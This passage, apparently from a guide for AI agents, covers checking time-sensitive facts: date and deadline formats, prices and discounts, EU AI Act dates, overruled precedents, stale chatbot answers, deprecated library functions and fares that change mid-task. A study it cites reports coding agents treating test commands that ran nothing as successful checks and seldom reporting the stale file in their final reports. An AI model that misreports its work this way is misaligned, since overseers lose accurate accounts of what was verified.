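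Both kinds of mistake come from accepting or rejecting the user's premise without checking it. The agent should check the premise as a separate claim, using the same steps. One altered question was about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. One of the answer options matched a description in the BBC's article word for word, but the article used that description for the nine people who died.

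## Dates, prices and laws

Before checking a fact, an agent has to restate it in full. For a price, this means including the currency and whether tax is included. For a law, it means including the jurisdiction and the date the law starts to apply. If one of these details is missing, an answer can mislead even when its number is right.

### Dates

A complete date includes the year and, for a future event, whether the organizer has announced, confirmed or postponed it. Years in advance, the organizers of the Tokyo Olympics set the opening for 24 July 2020. In March 2020 they postponed the Games, which opened on 23 July 2021 and kept the name "Tokyo 2020". A model trained on text from 2019 would have given the original date, which every official source confirmed at the time. An agent should therefore rely on the organizer's latest notice.

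An agent should write the month as a word, because 8/7/2026 means 8 July to a reader in London and 7 August to a reader in New York.

A deadline also needs a time zone. Many academic conferences set theirs at 23:59 "anywhere on Earth", which means 23:59 in the last time zone to reach midnight. A deadline of 15 May then falls at 12:59 on 16 May in London, so an agent that assumed London time would wrongly tell an author that morning that the deadline had passed.

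The agent also has to know what must happen by the deadline. An application posted on the last day meets a deadline for sending but not one for receipt. A company can also set different deadlines for the same act in different countries. In a guide for travel agencies, Air Canada (2019) gave Canadian agencies until 23:59 on the day of issue to void a ticket, and US agencies until 23:59 local time on the next business day. The Canadian rule didn't specify local time, although Canada has six time zones.

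A deadline given as a length of time needs a start date. Under Air Canada's *Refund and Exchange Policy in Case of Death*, the airline or travel agency must receive the refund request and proof of death within 90 days of the return date on the ticket. If someone bought a ticket on 1 March with a return on 1 June, the deadline is 30 August. An agent that remembered "90 days" but counted from the purchase date would get 30 May, which is before the return flight.

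### Prices

A complete price includes the seller, product, plan, amount, currency, unit (such as per month or per user), region and date. It also states whether the amount includes tax and whether it is the list price or a discount. The authoritative source for these details is the seller's price page or the total at checkout, where taxes and fees appear. A German supplier that quotes businesses €100 before tax has to charge consumers €119 at the standard 19% VAT rate, so both figures can be correct.

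Temporary discounts are easy to mistake for the normal price. When Mistral launched its model Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, it charged half the list price. If an agent records only the discounted price, a user who budgets on it will pay twice that amount once the discount ends. Recording only the list price overstates the current price during the discount. A full answer gives both prices and the date the discount ends, if Mistral has announced one.

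Other discounts have no end date but apply only to some uses. In June 2026, Mistral charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens for "Mistral Large". High-volume work sent as a batch cost half as much, and repeated prompts could cut input costs by up to 90%. The claim "Mistral costs half that" was therefore true for only a minority of customers.

Comparison sites sometimes miscopy sellers' prices. AnotherWrapper's *Mistral Large 3 Pricing* (2026) lists $2 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens "as of August 25, 2026" and links to Mistral as its source. At those prices, a request with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost 30 cents, compared with 8 cents at Mistral's June prices. Mistral may have raised its price between June and August, or the site may have used another model's price. Mistral's own price page would show which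 explanation is right. The site also gives a "blended" price of $7 per million tokens, which is wrong because $7 is the price of two million tokens, one million input and one million output.

### Laws

A complete legal statement names the jurisdiction, the law and provision, who has to comply, and the law's status on the date in question. "The minimum wage is $7.25" is true of the US federal minimum, which has not changed since 2009, but many states set a higher one. A worker there who relied on the federal figure could accept less pay than the law requires.

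The recent history of the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, includes most of the statuses a law can have.

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Someone has put a text forward, but it binds nobody | The European Commission's November 2025 plan to change the AI Act |
| Enacted | The legislature has adopted the text | The final version of that change, signed on 8 July 2026 |
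| In force | The text has become part of the law | The change, from 27 July 2026 |
| Applicable | People must comply with a particular duty | Some duties for high-risk AI systems, from 2 December 2027 |
| Amended | A later law has changed the text | The AI Act, since 27 July 2026 |
| Suspended | A court or government has stopped a rule for a time | An agency's rule that a court blocks during a lawsuit |
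| Repealed | The legislature has ended the law | A tax that ended in 2025, though people may still owe it for 2024 |
| Overruled | A court has rejected the rule set by an earlier decision | *Chevron*, since 28 June 2024 |

The most common mistake is to confuse "in force" with "applicable", and even lawyers make it in their articles. While the change to the AI Act was still awaiting final approval, an article on the legal news site Mondaq described some of the Act's obligations as "initially intended to enter into force in August 2026". The Act had been in force since 1 August 2024, and those obligations were due to apply in August 2026.

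### How the EU moved its dates for high-risk AI

The AI Act places duties such as risk management and record-keeping on the providers of high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The original start dates are in Article 113, which Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces. The new dates are in Article 1(40) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

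| High-risk systems | Original start | Start under the Omnibus | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

An agent can't assume that a scheduled change happened just because its date has passed. A model trained before July 2026 is likely to have learned the original dates. If it answers "2 August 2026" when asked when the Annex III duties start, the answer is stale, because that was the legal start date only until 27 July 2026. Concluding after 2 August that the duties now apply would be a further error, because the EU postponed them six days before they would have begun and they never took effect on that date.

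The right answer about when the Annex III duties would start depended on the day the question was asked. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published the proposal on 19 November 2025. A text from the Council of the European Union (2026) records the Parliament's position of 16 June but leaves the date of the Council's own decision blank. The trade association Leaseurope reported that ministers had also adopted the text in June and that it was awaiting publication. The Omnibus was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. On 20 July, a careful agent would have answered that the duties were still due to start on 2 August, but that the EU had adopted a postponement that was about to take effect.

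The Commission's proposal already listed 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible start dates, so a model trained in early 2026 could have learned the new dates before they were law. Giving them as the law would have been wrong in June but correct in July, even if the model had learned nothing new in between.

Even an official page can give the wrong answer. The version of the AI Act that the EU published in its Official Journal in 2024 will always contain the original dates, because the journal records what the EU adopted at the time. The agent needs either the consolidated version, which incorporates later amendments, or the amending law itself. It should read the articles as well as the preamble. The preamble to the Omnibus gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for the high-risk duties as a whole, and so does Leaseurope's summary. Someone who relied on either could conclude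 that Annex I products were delayed by two years instead of one.

The Omnibus also added two prohibitions to the AI Act, so "The AI Act was delayed" is a misleading summary, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. From 2 December 2026, a year before the Annex III duties start, the Act bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. An agent that mixes up the two years gives a company bad advice.

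The start date alone may not determine what a particular company has to do. The duties apply to high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Even without such a change, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent asked "Do the rules apply to us?" therefore needs to know what the system does, when the company first put it on the market and who uses it.

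### Court decisions and citators

Legislatures amend the text of a law, but the text of a court decision stays the same when a later court overrules it. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 US Supreme Court decision, let states regulate abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb, provided they did not place an undue burden on the woman. The Court overruled it in June 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, but nothing in the text of *Casey* shows this.

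Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a database of the later decisions that cite it. The best-known American ones are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, part of Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. They show how later courts treated the case, with labels such as "followed", "distinguished", "criticized" and "overruled", and a coloured symbol warns of serious negative treatment. The lawyer then opens the negative decisions to see which court made them and which point of law they concern, because a case can lose its authority on one point and keep it on another.

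When a citator marks a case with a warning symbol, an agent should read further, because the case may still be good law. When the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, it said it was not calling into question earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*. A 2005 case that upheld an agency's rule under *Chevron* may therefore still be good law on that rule, even though its reasoning is out of date. Citators also make mistakes. *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (Hellyer, 2018) found that Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments in its sample.

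An agent also has to know which date matters. A repealed law often still governs what people did while it was in force. But when a precedent is overruled, courts usually apply the new rule to earlier events that are still in dispute. So a lawyer who challenges a 2020 regulation today generally argues under the decision that replaced *Chevron*, although *Chevron* was good law in 2020.

Early AI tools for legal research did not reliably avoid overruled cases, even when their makers also sold citators. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put just over 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, and found rates between 17% and 33%. In one example, Lexis+ AI gave the undue-burden test from *Casey* as current law, almost two years after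 *Dobbs* overruled that case. Other answers described rules that had never existed, so the overall rates do not show how often a tool relied on outdated law. Both companies have since changed their products, so these rates describe earlier versions.

*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested models on 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which one overruled the other. The models did worse on older cases, and in open-ended tasks they sometimes proposed impossible relationships, such as a case overruling a later one. An agent can easily catch that mistake by comparing the dates of the two decisions, but a missed overruling is harder to catch and more dangerous.

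Many agents cannot open a commercial citator, but they can search for the case name with "overruled" and read the court's later decisions on the same point. Finding no sign of an overruling this way is weaker evidence than a clean result from a citator, and a lawyer would want to know which of the two the agent had.

### A test of 15 assistants

Consumer assistants often give old values for facts like these. In early July 2026, Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* put 50 questions to 15 assistants in their default settings, once in German and once in English. The answers to 44 of the questions had recently changed. Of these, 12 concerned people and offices, 10 rules and laws, 6 prices and official amounts, 6 discontinued things, 5 new things and 5 one-off events. The other six were controls about facts that had not changed.

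The assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers, all to questions about changed facts. Search Engine World gives the error rate as 16%, or about one in six, but this includes the answers to the control questions. Without them, the assistants got 242 of 1,320 answers wrong, or 18%. The published examples include both stale answers and one that was apparently never true:

| Assistant's answer | Correct in July 2026 | Kind of error |
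|---|---|---|
| Mistral: Germany's Deutschlandticket, a monthly transport pass, costs €49 in 2026 | €63 | Stale (the 2024 price) |
| ChatGPT, in English: restaurant meals in Germany carry 19% VAT | 7% | Stale (the rate until the end of 2025) |
| Qwen, in German: the iPhone 16 is Apple's current series | iPhone 17 | Stale since September 2025 |
| Perplexity: Germany's basic tax allowance is €12,816 | €12,348 | Apparently never true |

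The author concludes that wrong answers are consistently out of date. Most of the published examples fit this pattern, but the tax allowance Perplexity gave does not, because it matches neither the 2025 figure nor the 2026 one.

Mistral and Qwen also attached a current date to an old fact. Mistral put "in 2026" next to a price from 2024, and Qwen labeled its answer "as of July 2026". An as-of date should show when the information was current, but these dates apparently showed only when the assistant wrote the answer, so readers would have been better off without them.

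Germany's restaurant tax shows how a true statement can be out of date. The reduced rate of 7% ended after 2023 and returned on 1 January 2026. Google AI Mode answered that the reduced rate had expired at the end of 2023. This was true, but it would lead someone asking about a meal in 2026 to conclude that the tax was 19%. An assistant relying on a page from 2023 would have given the right rate, but only because the 2023 and 2026 rates happen to be the same.

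Answers also differed by language. ChatGPT gave the new restaurant rate in German and the old one in English, while Qwen gave the current iPhone in English and the old one in German. These are single answers, so chance may explain the differences. An agent checking a German tax should still search in German, since the law and most official guidance are in German.

The assistants made no mistakes in 195 answers to the control questions. One of these questions was a good test of whether assistants would report a proposed change as if it had taken effect. A German commission had recommended raising the monthly broadcasting fee from €18.36 to €18.94, and the proposal was widely discussed but never enacted. All 15 assistants gave €18.36. This is encouraging, but the test covered only six control facts, and the fee's status may have been easy to find because so many people had written about it.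 The results do not support the author's claim that unchanged facts are completely safe in AI answers.

The error counts ranged from 0 in 100 answers for Claude to 52 for Microsoft's Copilot. Google's Gemini had 16 and its AI Mode 20, although Google runs the largest search engine. The author attributes the errors to assistants relying on memory, and says those that visibly searched every time stayed current. Copilot is a counterexample, since it visibly searched and still made the most errors.

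One author self-published this test for marketers. The author apparently both chose the questions and scored the answers, nearly all of which came from a single run in each language, and describes the counts as directional. The test is useful mainly for showing what outdated answers look like, and much less useful for ranking the assistants.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A wrong answer about a price or policy can also make a company liable to its customer. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought full-price flights, then asked for a partial refund. Air Canada refused because its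 policy did not cover requests made after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to another page of the website that stated this policy.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, and it must have made the statement negligently. The customer must have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

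Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, and that Air Canada had not explained why they should have to check one against the other.

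An agent that reports a price should say whether it includes taxes and charges, as the award to Moffatt shows. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way, without saying that taxes and charges were extra, and Moffatt took this as the full cost. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the two flights would have cost $979.48 with taxes and charges. That was $219.48 more than the $760 Moffatt expected, and it reduced the refund by the same amount. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36, so the difference was $650.88. Interest and fees brought the award to $812.02 in Canadian dollars.

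Air Canada had once had a policy similar to the one its chatbot described, though many accounts of the case treat the chatbot's answer as an invention. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, states that no such policy existed, which was true in November 2022. In *What are AC's rules on Bereavement Fares?* (2002), Yiu, a representative of the airline, wrote on a travel forum that customers could apply for a refund after travel, within 90 days of the bereavement. An undated CTV News guide describes after-travel refunds for international flights with the same time limit. In the forum post *Bereavement Fare* (JB0591, 2017), a customer thanked the airline for applying the discount after a trip.

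So the chatbot probably gave an outdated policy with some details wrong. It counted the 90 days from the ticket date instead of the date of death, and it did not limit the refund to international flights, although Moffatt's flights were domestic. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision does not establish whether the chatbot used AI. It may have followed an old script that nobody had removed, even though the case is famous as an example of chatbot "hallucination". Air Canada's *Bereavement travel* page now rules out refunds for travel that has already happened.

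Whether the chatbot's answer was outdated or invented did not matter to the tribunal, because a customer who relies on a false answer loses the same money either way. A company that wants to prevent another case needs to know the difference, because each problem has its own fix. It has to find and remove every copy of an old policy when the policy changes to prevent outdated answers, and keep the chatbot from answering when no policy covers the question to prevent invented ones.

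### Liability since *Moffatt*

Courts have added little since 2024 to the law on chatbots that give wrong prices or terms. The PYMNTS article names no later ruling of this kind, despite its title. In *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha note that *Moffatt* does not bind South African courts and that no reported case there has tested the question. They predict that the same reasoning would persuade a South African court.

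In *Moffatt*, Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal the relevant part of them, so Rivers had no contract to consider. A company that produced clear terms, or showed a prominent warning next to the chatbot, might do better. McMillan recommends such warnings but cautions that they may not fully protect a company. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that even if a chatbot has no power to change a contract, its answer may still mislead a customer who then has a claim for the loss.

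Most disputes never reach a ruling. In April 2025, a support chatbot for the programming tool Cursor told customers that they could use it on only one device. The chatbot had invented this policy, so the error was not an outdated fact. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in 2026 a chatbot at the dealership BMW Toronto offered too much to buy back a customer's car. The dealer withdrew the offer, then honoured it after the broadcaster CBC called. Nothing suggests that the price had ever been right, so it was probably not an outdated fact either. Because the dealer gave in, the case does not show what a court would have decided.

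A customer who relies on an obviously mistaken price may get less legal protection than one who relies on a plausible but wrong policy. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to enforce orders for laser printers that a website had priced at S$66 instead of S$3,854, because the buyers knew that the price was a mistake. The case did not involve a chatbot, and the law differs between countries. But Moffatt also had to show that relying on the chatbot's answer was reasonable, which would have been much harder if it had quoted an obviously mistaken fare, such as $5.

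An agent that buys things for a user should therefore not treat a seller's chatbot as the primary source, even if the law might later hold the seller to its answer. Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision. An agent could have opened the policy that the chatbot linked to, seen that it contradicted the chatbot's answer, and asked the airline in writing before paying. The agent should also save the chatbot's answer, as Moffatt did. Their screenshot showed the exact wording and the 90-day limit, and Air Canada did not dispute it.

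## How software and online platforms behave now

An agent can often test a claim about software by trying it, which it can't do with a claim about who governs Pennsylvania. This is useful because few facts change as often as those about software. New releases alter features, usage limits, default settings, the names of available models, and programming interfaces (APIs). *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, lists 63 releases that changed documented behaviour between the recording of an earlier course and the book's final check. It puts the half-life of such a reference work at weeks. A single command may stay accurate for much longer, since a book becomes outdated when any one of the things it describes changes.

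### Version and scope

A true statement about software needs a version, which identifies the release, and a scope, which identifies the product, plan, country or account it covers. The correct answer then depends on more than the fact φ and the time *t*:

*a\**(φ, *t*, *v*, *s*)

Here *v* is the version and *s* the scope. Two people can ask the same question at the same moment and need different answers.

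OpenAI's *ملاحظات الإصدار* (2026), its release notes, announced a model called GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026. Subscribers on five plans could use it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in the Work part of ChatGPT, but not in ordinary chats. Access also depended on their region, their employer's settings and whether the rollout had reached their account. "ChatGPT has GPT-6.1 Terra" could therefore be true for one subscriber and false for another.

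A company may also retire a model from one product but keep it in another. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but stayed in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* reports the same plan for the older model o3, whose last day in ChatGPT is 26 August. A model that stays in the API may still be retired there later. OpenAI kept the GPT-5.1 models in the API when it removed them from ChatGPT in March, but *Deprecation notice*, a post on its developer forum, lists several of them for shutdown in the API on 23 July.

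Suppose an agent has a notice that GPT-5.5 will leave ChatGPT and Codex on 14 October 2026 but stay in the API. On 20 October, a user asks whether OpenAI has retired GPT-5.5. Answering "yes" could lead a programmer who uses the API to rewrite a working program, and answering "no" could send a ChatGPT user looking for a model that is no longer there. The agent should check that the retirement went ahead, because the notice shows only what OpenAI planned, and then answer separately for each product.

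The same name can also come to refer to a different model. In OpenAI's API, `gpt-5.6` is currently an alias for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. ChatGPT's "Medium" setting also switched to this model, and ShaggyBeats complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, that there was no warning. A reply cited OpenAI's Help Center, which confirmed that Medium and two higher settings now used GPT-5.6 Sol on eligible plans.

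### Code for the wrong version

Programmers build on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. When a library's developers deprecate a function, they advise against using it and usually plan to remove it. The machine-learning library PyTorch deprecated `torch.gels` in 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A model trained on years of public code has all three functions in its training data.

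Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, tested seven models on 145 such pairs of old and new functions. They took 28,125 pieces of public code that used one or the other, cut each off just before the call, and had the models write the next line. When a model used either function, it chose the deprecated one 25% to 38% of the time. In code that had originally used the old function, the models chose it 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 9% to 18% in up-to-date code. An agent working on an old project is therefore especially likely to add deprecated calls.

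These rates exclude most of the completions, because the models used one of the two functions in only 9% to 23% of them. Wang and colleagues also did not run the code, a limitation that *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) points out.

Many projects depend on an older version of a library, so the newest function isn't always the right one. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 328 problems, each of which names a version of one of 26 Python libraries, and runs their solutions with that version installed. In a problem that required a chart in version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn library, GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. Most of the versions date from before the models' training cutoffs, so the main difficulty was matching what a model had learned to the right version. The largest commercial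 models solved about half the problems.

The researchers tried helping the model by retrieving documentation for it or by letting it correct a failed solution after seeing the error from a test.

| Model | No help | With documentation | After seeing the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
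| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |

Running the code helped more than documentation, but the comparison slightly favored running the code, because the retrieval system found only about half of the relevant pages and the researchers supplied the test that revealed the error. Some corrections passed that test but failed the hidden tests that determined the score. In a separate experiment with agents that could search the web, also letting them run code raised the score in eight of nine set-ups. With one search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 41.7% to 55.3%.

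Documentation matters more when a change is newer than the model. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes from library versions released after December 2023, later than the models' cutoffs. When the models were given only a short description of the change, an average of 75% of their programs made some use of the new or altered function, and 43% of the programs that used it ran. With full documentation, these averages rose to 93% and 66%. Among all programs, including those that ignored the change, the share that both used it and ran rose from about 34% to 58%, by the researchers' counts.

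Asking the models to reason and then check their own code raised the 66% to about 74%. However, GPT-4o mini, the strongest model in the study, produced slightly fewer working programs with documentation than without it when a function's parameters had changed but its purpose had not.

Most of these models were small and all are old, so current models may do considerably better. Still, a finding from October 2026 is consistent with the earlier results. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, a system that combined current documentation with automatic checks cut library errors by more than 40% for the models that made the most such errors, and improved the correctness of their code by up to 16%.

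Searching can worsen a mistake about which software version is installed. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a project tied to old versions of Django, a framework for building websites. The agent assumed a newer feature was available, searched for evidence about it, and wrote the repair in the modern style. It had not checked the installed version, although it could have done so on the same computer.

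### Testing the software itself

An agent can get a library's version from the package manager that installed it, then read the function's code in the installed copy. To find out whether an API offers a model, the agent can send a very short request with the model's exact name. For an app, it can open the settings page in the user's account. Each of these counts as checking the fact, because the software itself is the best evidence of what it does.

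The agent has to make sure it can answer the question from the test it runs. For example, according to OpenAI's *Codex Models*, the file `config.toml` sets the default model for Codex on the user's computer. If the file doesn't name a model, Codex uses a recommended one, so the agent can't tell from the file alone which model that is.

A test shows only how one version behaves for one account at one moment. If a request to a model fails, the company may have removed the model, but the name could also have a typo, the account could lack permission or the service could be down. Some tests are too risky for an agent to run, such as pressing a button on a live account to find out whether it deletes files.

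A test can even appear to succeed when it has tested nothing. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied instruction files, which coding agents read at the start of every session. The file for one project, pyflow, gave a command for running its tests, but the developers had since moved them to another folder. The researchers planted eight bugs in pyflow and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix each of them five times with the outdated command in the file.

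The agents used the outdated path in 78 of the 80 runs. In 64 runs, at least one attempt on that path ran no tests, but the system marked none of these attempts as errors. The agents had passed the output through a second program to shorten it, and the system reported only that the second program had worked. In 19 of its 40 runs, Sonnet first checked its repair with a command that ran no tests. This never happened when the researchers corrected the file.

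The agents recovered and fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs. Sonnet needed about two more steps per run than the six or so it took with a correct file. The danger is greater for an agent that stops after the first apparent success. It should read the output and confirm how many tests ran. It can also run the test before the repair, when the test should fail.

### When documentation and behaviour disagree

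A test shows what the software does, but it may not show what the developer intended or whether the behaviour will last. Other evidence can help establish both.

| Evidence | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the user's system | What happens now, with this version and account | Covers one case and may have gone wrong |
| Official documentation | What the developer intends and supports | May be out of date or describe another version |
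| Changelog (a list of changes by release) | When a behaviour changed | May omit a change, or list one that hasn't reached the user |
| Forum post | Problems that the developer hasn't documented | Often leaves out the author's version or plan |

Many apparent conflicts between sources arise because a claim doesn't say which products or users it covers. *The GPT-5.3-Codex Countdown* (2026), a blog post, reports that GPT-5.2 vanished from ChatGPT's menu on 12 June 2026 without notice, although OpenAI's official page gave 10 August as its shutdown date. According to an earlier post on the same blog, *The June–July 2026 Model Sunset* (2026), people who signed in to Codex with a ChatGPT account had already lost GPT-5.2 on 2 June, while those who used an API key would keep it until the API's shutdown date. The August date therefore probably never applied to ChatGPT. There had also been some notice,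 because The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* had given 5 June as the retirement date for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

Differences in scope don't explain every conflict. The first blog post also gives 30 June as the date from which the API would block new requests to GPT-5.2-Codex, but the forum notice gives 23 July. An agent with an API key could have checked whether the model was still available by sending it a request on 1 July.

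Official documentation can also contradict itself. OpenAI's *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), the release notes for 10 September, give two lists of the plans that would get a new file feature, and only one includes the cheaper Go plan. A Go subscriber who finds the feature in the app can conclude that the plan includes it, but if it is missing, the rollout may not have reached them yet.

Forum posts are most useful for suggesting what to test. In a reply to the *Deprecation notice*, a user warns that OpenAI's documentation names an ineffective replacement for a search model that is being retired, and recommends `gpt-5-search-api` instead. An agent can try both replacements rather than decide which source to trust.

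If a test contradicts the documentation, the agent should confirm that the test ran and that the documentation covers the installed version. If the two still disagree, the agent should trust the test about current behaviour, but be wary of relying on undocumented behaviour. A function that still works after being removed from the documentation may disappear in the next release.

The agent should also tell the user about the disagreement, particularly if the user can correct the document. Across the whole study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents used an outdated path in 133 runs but mentioned the problem in only 21 of their final reports, and they never corrected the file or suggested doing so. Their task was only to fix a bug, but the next agent would hit the same problem. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a program that warns an agent at the start of a session if code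 has changed but its description hasn't.

### What a model knows about its own product

Users often ask a chatbot about its own limits or prices, but the model's training ends before its release, and its developer can change the product at any time afterwards. Without search, the model's current information about its own product comes mostly from the system prompt.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, dated 1 September 2026, lists the company's current models and products for Claude, then warns that details may have changed. If a user asks about message limits, costs or how to do something in the app, Anthropic tells Claude to say that it doesn't know and give the address of the support site. This is sensible when Claude can't search, but an agent that can search should open the support site itself. Anthropic inconsistently tells Claude that it has no access to documentation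 and that it can search the documentation for one product, Claude Tag.

The September list of models also shows why the warning is needed. It names Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 among the most recent models, but the November study by Mehtiyev and colleagues used Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A chatbot still relying on the list would name outdated models as the latest.

Search doesn't always prevent such mistakes. For Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, a journalist asked three chatbots in September 2026 for the newest flagship Claude model. ChatGPT correctly named Claude Fable 5.1. Claude itself, running an older model with search turned on, answered that the newest public model was Claude Opus 5 and described Fable 5.1 as part of a restricted tier. The restricted model was in fact Mythos 5.1, so Claude gave the right names but was wrong about who could use Fable 5.1.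 One informal test can't show how often Claude makes such mistakes, but it does show that a model isn't an authority on its own product.

### How a platform ranks posts

An agent cannot answer some questions about online platforms by checking a page or setting. For example, a user might ask whether a social network reduces the reach of posts that contain links. Only the company can inspect the ranking system, and it may not want to explain how it works.

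If a company has said how its platform works, the agent should attribute the statement to the company and give its date. The statement is first-hand but may describe the company's aims rather than the results, or omit details that would help spammers. Even published code may not show fully how a platform behaves. Twitter released much of its recommendation code in March 2023 but withheld the trained models' weights and the training data, so outsiders could not reproduce the rankings.

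Outsiders can measure what happens to posts, much as Amani and colleagues counted chatbots' searches. Comparing existing posts with and without links gives weak evidence, because the two groups may differ in other ways. A better test is to write 200 similar posts and toss a coin to decide which ones get a link. If the linked posts got 30% fewer views, the links probably reduced the audience for that account during that period. This still wouldn't prove that the network penalizes links, because readers who follow a link may not come back to reply, and a system that favours posts with many replies would then show the post to fewer people. The agent should report the measured effect without presenting one explanation as the network's rule.

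Much of the advice about how social networks rank posts is folklore, such as the tip to put a link in the first comment instead of the post. Marketing sites may repeat such tips for years without citing a test or giving a date. The tips may be right, or may have been right under an earlier version of the ranking system. An agent can pass them on as common advice, but shouldn't present them as how the network works.

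## Facts that change while an agent is working

An agent can check a fact properly and still act on outdated information, because the fact can change between the check and the action. Suppose an agent opens an airline's website at 10:00 and finds a flight for $180. It compares the flight with others and recommends it at 10:25. The user approves, and the agent pays at 10:40. If the fare rose to $210 at 10:30, the recommendation was right when the agent made it, but the user paid $30 more than they agreed to.

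The example has a time of check (10:00), a time of decision (10:25) and a time of action (10:40). Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, use these times to split the age of the evidence into two parts:

*t*_action − *t*_check = (*t*_decision − *t*_check) + (*t*_action − *t*_decision)

The first part is the freshness gap, here 25 minutes, and the second is the execution gap, here 15 minutes. If such fares change every four hours on average (an invented rate), the survival formula gives a 0.85 chance that the $180 fare still holds at 10:40. Checking again at 10:25 would raise this to 0.94. Merimi and colleagues call this limit the freshness ceiling, because more research before the decision cannot raise the chance further. Only information that arrives after the decision can reduce the remaining risk.

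In computer security, acting on a fact that has changed since it was checked is called a "time of check to time of use" flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents that read something, such as a calendar, in one step and assume in a later step that it hasn't changed. An attacker may make the change, but an ordinary fare rise has the same effect. Even if an agent checks a fare one minute before buying, the fare can rise in that minute. If the airline's system accepts a maximum price, the agent can submit one with the order so that the purchase fails if the fare is higher.

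### Age, lifetime and revalidation

A web cache stores copies of pages so that a browser doesn't have to fetch them again. It also has to decide when an old copy is still good enough. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, in *RFC 9111*, the internet standard for caches, define the terms exactly:

- A copy's age is the time since the original server produced it or last confirmed it.
- Its freshness lifetime is the time from when the server produced it until it expires. The copy is fresh while its age is less than this.
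- Revalidation means asking the server whether the copy is still current. The server either confirms it with a short reply or sends a new version.

If the airline said its fares were valid for 30 minutes, the fare quoted at 10:00 would expire at 10:30, and the agent would have to check it again before paying at 10:40.

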